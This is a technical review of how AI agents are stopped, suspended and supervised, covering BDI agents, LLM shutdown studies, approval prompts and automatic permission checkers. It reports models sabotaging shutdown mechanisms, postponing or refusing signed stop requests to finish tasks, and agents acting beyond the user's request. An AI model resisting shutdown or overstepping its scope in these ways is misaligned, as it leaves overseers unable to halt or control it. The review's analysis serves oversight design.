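Withdrawing the request is a new action that leaves things in a stable state. Harland and colleagues call this forward recovery. It doesn't undo the request, since the manager may already have read it.

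### The order in which subtasks stop

CALO aborts a task from the bottom up:

1. It withdraws the clearance request.
2. It drops the subgoals of obtaining clearance and tracking the paper.
3. It tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
4. It drops the goal of submitting the paper.

Each plan waits until its subtasks have finished their own clean-up. Otherwise a plan could clear away something that a subtask was still using.

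CALO suspends a task in two passes. It first marks the goal and everything beneath it as inactive, so that no part of the task can take another step. It then runs each plan's suspension procedure, from the top down. The top plan goes first because its procedure may abort everything below it, leaving no subtasks to suspend.

Neither operation interrupts an action halfway. If the command arrives while CALO is sending the clearance request, the request goes out and CALO withdraws it afterwards.

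Aborting a plan also differs from aborting a goal. Suppose Alice gets promoted, so she no longer needs her manager's approval. CALO aborts its plan for getting clearance and withdraws the request. It still has the goal of getting clearance, so it switches to the plan for senior employees, which only involves registering a form. This helps Alice, but someone who wants an agent to stop has to abort the goal, or the agent will look for another way to achieve it. LLM agents often look for another way when the scaffold refuses a tool call.

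### Why resuming takes fresh thought

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008), explains why an agent shouldn't automatically resume a suspended task. Each suspended task has a "reconsideration condition". In the paper's example, Alice can't afford both a laptop and a conference trip, so her software assistant, CALO, suspends the laptop purchase until more money arrives. By then, Alice may no longer want the laptop, or something more important may need the money. So when the condition is met, CALO reconsiders the task and can resume it, leave it suspended, choose a different plan or abort it.

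If CALO decides to resume a plan, it checks the plan's "in-conditions". Unlike preconditions, which only have to be true at the start, in-conditions must stay true for as long as the plan runs. If one has become false, CALO aborts the plan and tries another.

An LLM agent that restarts from its saved context has no such check unless a developer adds one. Zou and colleagues found that web agents often continue with outdated assumptions even when the user has just sent an update. A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) sets a sensible standard by requiring an interrupted agent to hold or cancel queued work, save its progress, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to continue. The agent fails if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working, or if it claims permission it was not given.

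### A stop the agent doesn't deliberate about

In Rao and Georgeff's cycle, an order to stop is one more event for the agent to deliberate about. Harland and colleagues change the cycle so that the agent carries out any suspension or abort that is due before it selects an intention or executes a plan step. Its deliberation about other goals therefore cannot affect whether the stop happens.

A designer still has to connect the user's command to this mechanism. Harland and colleagues cover what happens once someone has decided to stop a task, but not who may decide. In the earlier paper, an agent may refuse another agent's request to suspend a task, depending on the relationship between them, but CALO's user has complete authority over CALO. A plan's suspension procedure can let the plan run to the end, for instance if it is quick and uses no resources. This is an exception to the user's command,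 though a person wrote it in advance and an overseer can read it.

Harland and colleagues define the operations formally and show how to add them to an existing BDI program automatically. They ran a prototype on Alice's example but did not prove any properties of the method, such as that an abort always leaves a stable state. They also assume that clean-up procedures always finish, never fail and are never interrupted. They acknowledge that real procedures can fail, in which case the agent abandons the clean-up. If the company's mail server were down, for example, CALO would stop cleaning up, and the clearance request would stay with the manager.

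### Telling the model or halting the scaffold

Someone can try to stop an LLM agent by sending the model a message, but this only adds text to its context. They can also have the scaffold end the run, which takes effect whatever the model has written.

The legal scholar Oren Perez builds on this difference in *The Law of Stop* (2026). He writes that an instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs", however firmly someone phrases it. The program that carries out the model's output, by which he means the scaffold and the services it connects to, is conventional software, and an operator can halt it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

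Perez cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials and thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite being told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Perez warns that such tests use artificial situations and don't measure how common the behavior is. Still, the results show that halting the scaffold works only if the agent can't alter the shutdown mechanism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends putting shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them.

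Even a halt in the scaffold needs careful programming. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the approval pauses, cancel commands and time limits in popular software for building agents. It used no language model, because the question was whether the surrounding code worked. In several independently designed products, sensitive actions could still run while the agent was paused or after someone had cancelled it, which users assume won't happen. For example, while one action waited for approval, another that had started alongside it could still go through. The remedy was a single gate, outside the agent software, that every action had to pass. The gate does the same job as CALO's first pass, which marks every subtask inactive before anything else happens.

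A complete halt may also involve several companies. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an LLM agent: the model's output, the connections to tools, the server that runs the scaffold, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the provider stops serving the model, tool calls the model has already issued may still run. If the user's company shuts down the scaffold's server, someone can restart the scaffold elsewhere. None of these halts recalls an email already sent or reverses a payment already made.

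### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message is still often the only control available, so it matters how often models obey one. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence. They interrupted mainly open-weight models while they were reasoning about single problems in mathematics and programming.

In one test, researchers closed the section of text set aside for reasoning, which should have made the model answer at once. On hard problems, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks where the required format left no room for this, the models reasoned in code comments instead. In another test, the researchers asked the model to hurry. On hard problems, some models then stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by as much as 30%.

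The researchers also inserted corrections to the problem partway through. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when a correction came late, often because the model treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem. They then added a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified the correction. The added sentence removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones.

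These were single questions without tools, so the results don't show how an agent responds to an order to stop. But the same doubt could affect such an order, because a model can't tell from the text alone who wrote it.

### Stop requests with a signature

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to check the signature on a request to stop. They cut off recorded agent sessions partway, added a request to stop and collected the model's response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check. An ordinary program called the controller signed each request with a secret key, and the model's instructions identified the key of its trusted operator. If the model asked for a check, the controller reported whether the signature was valid.

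Researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks in each of three settings, using six versions of a request to stop at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused or tried to keep working.

| Setting | Non-compliant | Did not stop, for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** (fixing bugs in software) | 0.8% | 3.2% |
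| **Terminal-Bench 2** (tasks on a command line) | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| **SWE-chat** (recorded work with real developers) | 1.4% | 3.3% |

The last column, calculated from the published stop rates, also includes responses that contained neither a valid stop command nor further work. Many of these may be formatting mistakes rather than resistance, but an operator who relies on the model's reply would still have no confirmation that the agent was stopping.

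Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests on the first two settings without signatures or any way to check them. In those runs they counted every response other than a stop as non-compliant, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns headed "did not stop" in the next table, which covers Terminal-Bench. The last column comes from another test without signatures, in which the researchers planted a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read while working. The right response was to ignore that request.

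| Model | Signed: non-compliant | Signed: did not stop | Unsigned: did not stop | Planted: wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
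| **Claude Fable 5** | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when the request had a signature. DeepSeek did much worse, mostly because some of its responses contained neither a stop command nor further work, so it may have struggled with the longer instructions. On SWE-bench, removing the signatures raised its non-compliance from 3.6% to 16.0%, and Kimi's from 0.3% to 11.0%.

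The wording of the request also affected whether models stopped. In the unsigned Terminal-Bench runs, models failed to stop in 23.7% of cases when simply told to stop and not continue with the task, which is close to what Summer Yue typed to OpenClaw. The rate fell to 3.1% when they were told that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. It was highest, at 31.1%, when they were warned that they had used 95% of their token budget, even though the warning included an order to stop immediately. Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of those cases. Some models apparently treated the warning as a deadline. Kimi responded to one, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

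Models from the same company can also differ widely in how reliably they stop. In a smaller test with a plain, unsigned order to stop, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of 50 SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Opus 5 stopped in all of them.

### What a signature can't fix

Some models verified a request and still didn't comply. The controller had confirmed the signature before 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat cases made up about 0.8% of all SWE-chat tests. In one case, Kimi checked a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

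Some of these responses were not refusals. Among the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose stated reasons the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but postponed doing so in 18.5%. In another 25.8%, it gave the task priority over the order.

The planted requests show why developers can't solve the problem just by training models to obey every stop message. Gemini rarely ignored genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored all the planted requests and almost half of the genuine unsigned ones. With only 32 planted requests per model, small differences mean little, but the gap between these two models is large. Since the planted requests had no signature check, the test doesn't show whether one would have prevented the false stops.

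False orders can cause worse harm than wasted time. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

*ShutdownMod* is a limited guide to real use. It replayed recorded sessions and blocked any further commands, so no test had to end a running process. All the tasks involved software. The tests also can't detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending a stop request.

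The controller is ordinary code that can tell whether a request is genuine. A better design would put the same code in the scaffold, which could then end the run as soon as it verified a signature, without asking the model. An authorized stop would no longer depend on the model's compliance, though the model's behavior could still affect the clean-up.

### A database migration stopped halfway

Killing a process usually halts it reliably, but this amounts to dropping the task. Perez compares this with industrial safety, where some machines can safely lose power at once and others need a controlled shutdown first. Anyone can be allowed to use an escalator's stop button because stopping an escalator is generally safe. At a chemical plant, an abrupt stop could release heat and pressure, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

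Agents that change several connected systems are more like the plant. Suppose a shop stores each customer's address as one block of text, and an LLM agent has to split the addresses into columns for street, city and postcode. The agent copies the 100,000 addresses in batches of 1,000. The table lists the agent's steps and a clean-up action for each.

| Step | Clean-up action |
|---|---|
| **1. Close the form that customers use to change their address** | Reopen the form |
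| **2. Add the new columns** | Delete the new columns |
| **3. Copy the addresses in 100 batches** | None needed, because deleting the new columns removes the copies |
| **4. Switch the delivery software to the new columns** | Switch it back to the old column |
| **5. Delete the old column** | None available |
| **6. Reopen the form** | None needed |

If someone kills the agent's process after batch 40, deliveries continue because the delivery software still uses the old column. But the form stays closed, because the agent would have reopened it in step 6 and no other program has instructions to do so. Customers who move house can't update their addresses, and parcels start going to the wrong places.

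Databases offer some protection against half-finished work because an agent can group changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. If the agent had copied all the addresses in one transaction, killing the agent partway through would have removed the partial copy. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that transactions work badly for long jobs. An ordinary database transaction also wouldn't reopen a form on the shop's website.

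To abort the migration after batch 40, the scaffold would delete the new columns and reopen the form. If the agent had finished steps *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, and *C*ᵢ is the clean-up action for step *i*, the clean-up sequence is

*C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁.

The scaffold has to undo the steps in reverse order. After step 4, for instance, it must switch the delivery software back before it deletes the new columns, or the software will have no addresses to use.

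To suspend the migration, the scaffold would keep the 40,000 copied addresses, record the last finished batch and reopen the form. Before resuming with batch 41, the agent would have to close the form again and recopy any address that a customer had changed in the meantime. It should also check that the shop still wants the new columns.

When a process is killed, it may be unclear whether its last action went through. If the agent had sent batch 41 but received no reply, the database might or might not contain it. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that solve this by saving a completion record together with the change. Here, each batch could write its number to a progress table in the same transaction as the addresses. The scaffold could then look up the last completed batch there instead of relying on the model's account of what it had done.

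### Defining a safe state

The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to have a stop control that brings them "to a halt in a safe state". According to Perez, it doesn't define such a state or explain how a system should reach one. For the migration, a developer could write the definition as a condition that the scaffold can test:

safe = form open ∧ the column in use for deliveries is complete.

After batch 40, only the first part is false. The scaffold can reach a safe state by reopening the form, and someone can decide later what to do with the half-filled columns. In an emergency, this is better than running the whole clean-up sequence, because each extra action could go wrong.

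After step 5, the agent can't go back. The old text may have included notes such as "use the side door", which don't fit in any of the new columns. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action *a* is reversible if some sequence of actions π restores the earlier state:

result(result(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*.

Without a backup, no sequence of actions can restore the deleted notes. But the new columns are complete, so the cleanup is to finish the task by reopening the form, which is enough to make the state safe.

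### Who does the cleaning up?

The easiest approach is to ask the model to undo its own actions. It then has to work out from its context and the tool descriptions which actions to reverse and how. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticizes existing systems for relying on this, because the model can get the details wrong. In the migration, the model could delete the old column instead of the new ones. Context compaction might also have removed the record of what it changed.

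This approach also depends on the cooperation of the model being stopped. If someone stopped it for misbehaving, they have little reason to trust it with the repairs. A clean-up period would also give the model a chance to finish the task. In *ShutdownMod*, 14.4% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench argued that the work was nearly done. Because a programmer had written each clean-up procedure beforehand, Harland and colleagues could assume that nobody would interrupt it. For an LLM agent, the same assumption would create a period in which nobody could stop it. If the model has to help, the scaffold should allow only the clean-up actions on a prepared list and halt the agent completely after a time limit.

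The alternative is to prepare the clean-up in advance and have ordinary code run it. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 as the "saga", which splits a long job into short transactions and gives each one a compensating action that makes up for its effects. Several LLM agent systems have borrowed the idea. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of its agents' actions so that an "undo agent" can reverse them. But a language model still chooses SagaLLM's compensating actions and their inputs, so a person should review them before the job starts.

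BDI programmers attach clean-up procedures to whole plans. An LLM agent usually has no plan library, so developers have to attach the procedures to individual tools. Reversing the agent's actions one by one works reasonably well for an abort, but badly for a suspension. In Alice's case, reversing them would cancel her paper number along with the clearance request, because nothing in the list of actions shows that a suspended paper still needs its number. Someone has to specify what each kind of task should keep when it is suspended. Shell commands are harder to reverse, since nobody can prepare a clean-up action for every command a model might write.

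A clean-up action can also cause damage if the world has changed. Another program may have started using the new address columns, and deleting them would break that program. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of coordination between agents as an open problem. The scaffold should at least test the preconditions of a clean-up action just before running it, as it would for any other action.

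Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running LLM agents, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of them. A sensible first step is the Five-Plane proposal to sort actions in advance by whether someone can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and to require explicit authorization for the last group. In the migration, deleting the old column would need that authorization. The shop could also take the deletion out of the agent's task and keep the old column for a month after the switch. This would use some extra storage, but every change the agent makes would then have a clean-up action.

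## When should a monitor call in a person?

Requiring a person to authorize irreversible actions gives little protection if the person approves requests without reading them. People tend to do this when nearly every request is harmless, and hospitals have found a similar problem with alarms. Wilkins, Lee and Berry, in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, cite a pediatric intensive care unit where 86% of the alarms were false. They wanted to build a monitor that people wouldn't learn to ignore.

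### The value of an alert

In the early 2000s, David Wilkins and his colleagues wrote a program that monitored army operations for a commander by comparing location reports from hundreds of soldiers and vehicles with a plan. If the program had reported every deviation, a unit running late would have triggered a new alert every second as it fell further behind, and the commander would soon have stopped reading the alerts.

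Wilkins and colleagues sorted the possible alerts into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| **Plan constraint violated** | A unit is late or in the wrong place |
| **Policy constraint violated** | A robot's battery is running low |
| **New opportunity** | An unplanned target appears |
| **Adversarial activity** | Hostile vehicles approach |
| **Projection** | A robot is falling behind and will probably miss a deadline |
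| **Contingency plan suggested** | The enemy reaches a place for which the plan includes a prepared response |
| **System problem** | Sensor reports stop arriving |
| **Reporting requirement** | A robot sees a fire, and its user has asked to hear about fires |

They distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps somebody make a decision. The value of an alert also depends on how disruptive the interruption is, so useful news may have to wait while the commander deals with something more urgent. A reminder that contains nothing new can still be worth sending if the commander has a decision coming up and may have forgotten a relevant fact.

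The program used thresholds that the commander or the plan could change. It didn't calculate these values from probabilities, because much of the necessary knowledge existed only in experts' heads. By default, it ignored delays of less than 30 seconds and position errors of less than 150 metres. After warning that a friendly unit was at risk from its own side's fire, it suppressed similar warnings about that unit for 120 seconds. It assumed that the commander might have forgotten any alert more than 12 minutes old. Some checks also depended on the task. One soldier in position may be enough for a squad to observe a valley, but an attack may need the whole squad.

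In a detailed 90-minute simulation, the program received more than 45,000 events. The battalion commander's copy issued 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds, while a platoon commander's copy issued only 7 because few of the events affected that platoon's plan. The developers and their military advisers judged that the program had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. These results are encouraging, but some of the judges had helped develop the system, and the evaluation didn't measure whether commanders made better decisions with it.

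The researchers then adapted the program in about a week to monitor small teams of robots that chased moving targets. When a robot lost sight of its target, the program immediately alerted the robot's own control software, which could start searching. The program alerted the human operator only if the robot hadn't found the target after a set interval. In tests with simulated and physical robots, the researchers again found that the program caught every important situation.

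### Ask, wait or act

An agent may need an answer from a person who doesn't reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Adjustable autonomy means that an agent varies how much it decides for itself. Each researcher in their group used an assistant at work called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

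The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in meeting rooms not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then had Friday act by itself if no answer came within five minutes. This helped, but some of the failures that followed were dramatic. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalized from earlier examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting after getting no answer for five minutes. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

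The researchers replaced the fixed rule with a choice among strategies. A means the agent decides, H means it asks the human, and D means it gains time, for instance by delaying the meeting. The table gives the expected value they calculated for each of four strategies, in arbitrary units. The user is an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting.

| Strategy | Small meeting, user in office | Small meeting, user away | Large meeting, user away |
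|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** decide alone | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| **H:** ask and keep waiting | −277 | −6 × 10⁷ | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| **HA:** ask, then decide alone if no answer comes | 41.9 | 31.4 | 14.6 |
| **HDA:** ask, buy time, then decide alone | 42.05 | 28.0 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses for H arise because the model assumes that the cost of keeping people waiting grows exponentially. If decision quality stays constant over time, the value of HA is

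*F*(*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *F*)(*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>2</sub>),

where *F* is the chance that the user answers within the time limit, *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the expected quality of the user's decision and the agent's, *W*<sub>1</sub> is the average cost of waiting when an answer comes, and *W*<sub>2</sub> is the cost of waiting until the limit. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so *F* depended heavily on where they were. Buying time was most useful when an answer was fairly likely but not imminent.

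The new Friday used a Markov decision process, a method that chooses the action with the best expected result in each state, taking possible future outcomes into account. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. Over seven months in 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and the new version never repeated the earlier serious errors. Some users started arriving early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

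Friday asked most often when rescheduling would be moderately disruptive, rather than when the stakes were highest. If rescheduling would cause little disruption, a mistake didn't matter much, and if it would cause a lot, Friday could confidently decide against it without asking.

For an LLM agent, the important design choice is what to do if nobody answers. Acting alone after five minutes is reasonable if the action is easy to reverse or the agent's judgement is nearly as good as the user's. Deleting someone's email meets neither condition, and waiting does little harm, so the agent should work on something else until it gets an answer.

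### Standing guidance

Friday's users also wanted to settle some decisions in advance. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and users could require it to ask before acting in certain situations. Friday then searched for the best strategy that obeyed these rules.

Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, developed this idea into a framework in which a supervisor sets policies that influence agents while they run. Some policies limit autonomy. A permission requirement makes an agent get approval before certain actions, and a consultation requirement makes it leave certain choices to the supervisor. Other policies are strategy preferences, which recommend ways of doing a task. Dana could tell her office assistant to ask before paying for a room, to let her choose if several are free, and to prefer rooms near reception. Myers and Morley's related paper *Directing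 Agent Communities* (2001) adds constraints that apply to a whole group of agents.

Policies can conflict. Dana might tell the assistant not to disturb her while it confirms the client's arrival time, but also to ask her before contacting anyone outside the company. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) classifies such conflicts and proposes methods that let agents keep working despite them. One simple method is to apply the strictest matching rule.

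*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes software that Yan built to resolve conflicts this way. It also reports a separate user study, which tested whether standing rules help people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. Another relied on automatic review by a model. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

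The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Because the study compared complete designs, it doesn't explain why people with fewer prompts approved more of the wrong actions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to make people judge them better.

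### How people respond to approval prompts

Scerri and colleagues assumed that when users answered, they answered correctly. That assumption is much less safe for the approval prompts of LLM agents.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To test people's attention, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, but the drop is consistent with fatigue.

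The content of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command. Agents present more information when they ask someone to approve a plan, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of these plans. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, but people clearly don't approve everything by reflex.

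Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared prompts directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only the final step looks harmless. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

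| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| **Exact tool arguments as well** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| **User's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| **Same facts, with the combined consequence stated** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

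Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because reviewing requests was their only task and half of the requests were bad. In ordinary work, a person may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

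### Letting a program screen the requests

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a program screens the agent's actions. Reading files and editing files inside the project normally need no further check. For riskier actions, a second language model checks the tool call against the user's messages. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a call approved. If it blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. A person is called in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Wilkins's robot monitor similarly gave the machine time to recover before alerting the operator.

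Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, far below the false-alarm rates of some runtime rules. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

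*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found this weakness to be much more serious. In its tests, the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's request. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. Automatic screening therefore seems much better at catching blatantly dangerous commands than at judging what a vague request permits. Asking the user is most useful when the request is vague.

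Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context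 or a correction. When Claude stopped by itself, it was asking the user to choose between approaches in 35% of cases and asking for approval in 11%, so in Myers and Morley's terms it consulted people more often than it sought permission.

These figures predate auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 with *Auto mode for Claude Code*. So they don't show whether people interrupt more or less once a program screens the actions.

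### A worked example

An approval prompt is worth sending if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of interrupting someone. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the chance that the person would catch the problem, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

The table's example is the agent that was moving a shop's customer addresses into new database columns. Each prompt is assumed to take five minutes of a developer's time, including the time to return to other work, and to cost $5. All the figures are invented except the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's test.

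| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Loss prevented if the developer catches everything | Loss prevented if the developer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy one batch of addresses** | 0.1% | $50 | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| **Switch the delivery software** | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $2.72 |
| **Delete the old column** | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | $27.20 |

The agent should ask about both the switch and the deletion if the developer is perfectly attentive, but only about the deletion if the developer is typical. The switch still has an expected loss of $20, so the shop should look for another protection, such as an automatic test of the delivery software.

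Asking about all 100 batches would cost $500 and prevent at most $5 of losses. It could also make the developer less attentive to the request to delete the column. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did over long sessions in Anthropic's test, the value of asking about the deletion would fall from $34 to $10.

The formula leaves out the harm of rejecting good actions. This can matter because participants in Hossain and colleagues' study rejected about 14% of legitimate requests even with the best prompt.

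### Where would the numbers come from?

The burden of interrupting people is the easiest to estimate, because a scaffold can record how long they take to answer. A company could measure how often its reviewers catch problems by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that can't run, as Anthropic's vendor did. These tests would add a few prompts, but without them a company has no good way to tell whether reviewers are approving requests carefully or out of habit.

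The chance of harm is harder to estimate because serious mistakes are rare. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. A user's past approvals are no substitute for data on harm. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. An agent that learned from those approvals could repeat the Friday agent's early mistakes.

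Losses vary too much between users for a model provider to set their values. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10. These ratings are useful for finding the riskiest kinds of work, but they don't measure how much losing a database would harm a particular user. The people who deploy an agent know more about that, though even they will often have to guess.

Rough guesses may be enough for many decisions. When Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in their model, Friday's behaviour changed little near the values they chose, but it was much more sensitive at other values. Wilkins and colleagues preferred a few broad levels of priority because precise calculations from an inaccurate model can create false confidence. I think their approach suits LLM agents better than a formula with invented probabilities, and the Five-Plane proposal's three groups of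 actions could serve as the levels. Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample as irreversible. If that is roughly right, asking before each one would mean about one prompt per 125 calls.

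## Can an LLM's stated beliefs and plans be trusted as a BDI agent's are?

A person deciding whether to interrupt an agent needs to know what it is about to do. With a BDI agent, they can look this up in its intention store, which holds the same data that the program executes. Suppose Dana's office assistant is a BDI program whose intention store contains a plan to book room 4. The interpreter takes its next action from that store, so the assistant will try to book room 4 unless something changes. If Dana edits the plan to name room 5, it will try to book room 5, and if she deletes the plan, it won't book anything. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion from the late 1990s, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe intentions in a running program as "a set of executing threads" that new information can interrupt.

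When an LLM agent writes "I'll book room 4 next", that sentence becomes part of the context, but the scaffold doesn't execute it. The model then generates a tool call, which may or may not be for room 4. The sentence is only evidence of what the call will be, and it takes experiments to find out how good that evidence is.

Reading a BDI agent's stores has limits too. An overseer can tell from an intention what the agent will attempt, but not whether it will succeed. The intention may also contain subgoals for which the agent hasn't chosen a plan yet. A plan named "tidy inbox" could delete everything, so the overseer has to read its steps. The agent's beliefs may be false, though it will still act on them.

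### Does the action follow the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of a chain of thought, which is legible if a person can follow it, faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and consistent if it matches the final output. A model could write a clear, harmless plan and then do something harmful, so legibility alone doesn't help an overseer much.

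One way to test whether an agent's stated reasoning affects its actions is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move a file that was locked in one version of its history and unlocked in the other. Using its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs of histories and the unlocked one in 37. The researchers then swapped the reasoning the model had written for the two versions, and the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. Changing the history but keeping the reasoning the same changed the decision in at most two pairs. The agent used its written reasoning much as a BDI agent uses its belief store, and it made the same kind of mistake when that reasoning was wrong.

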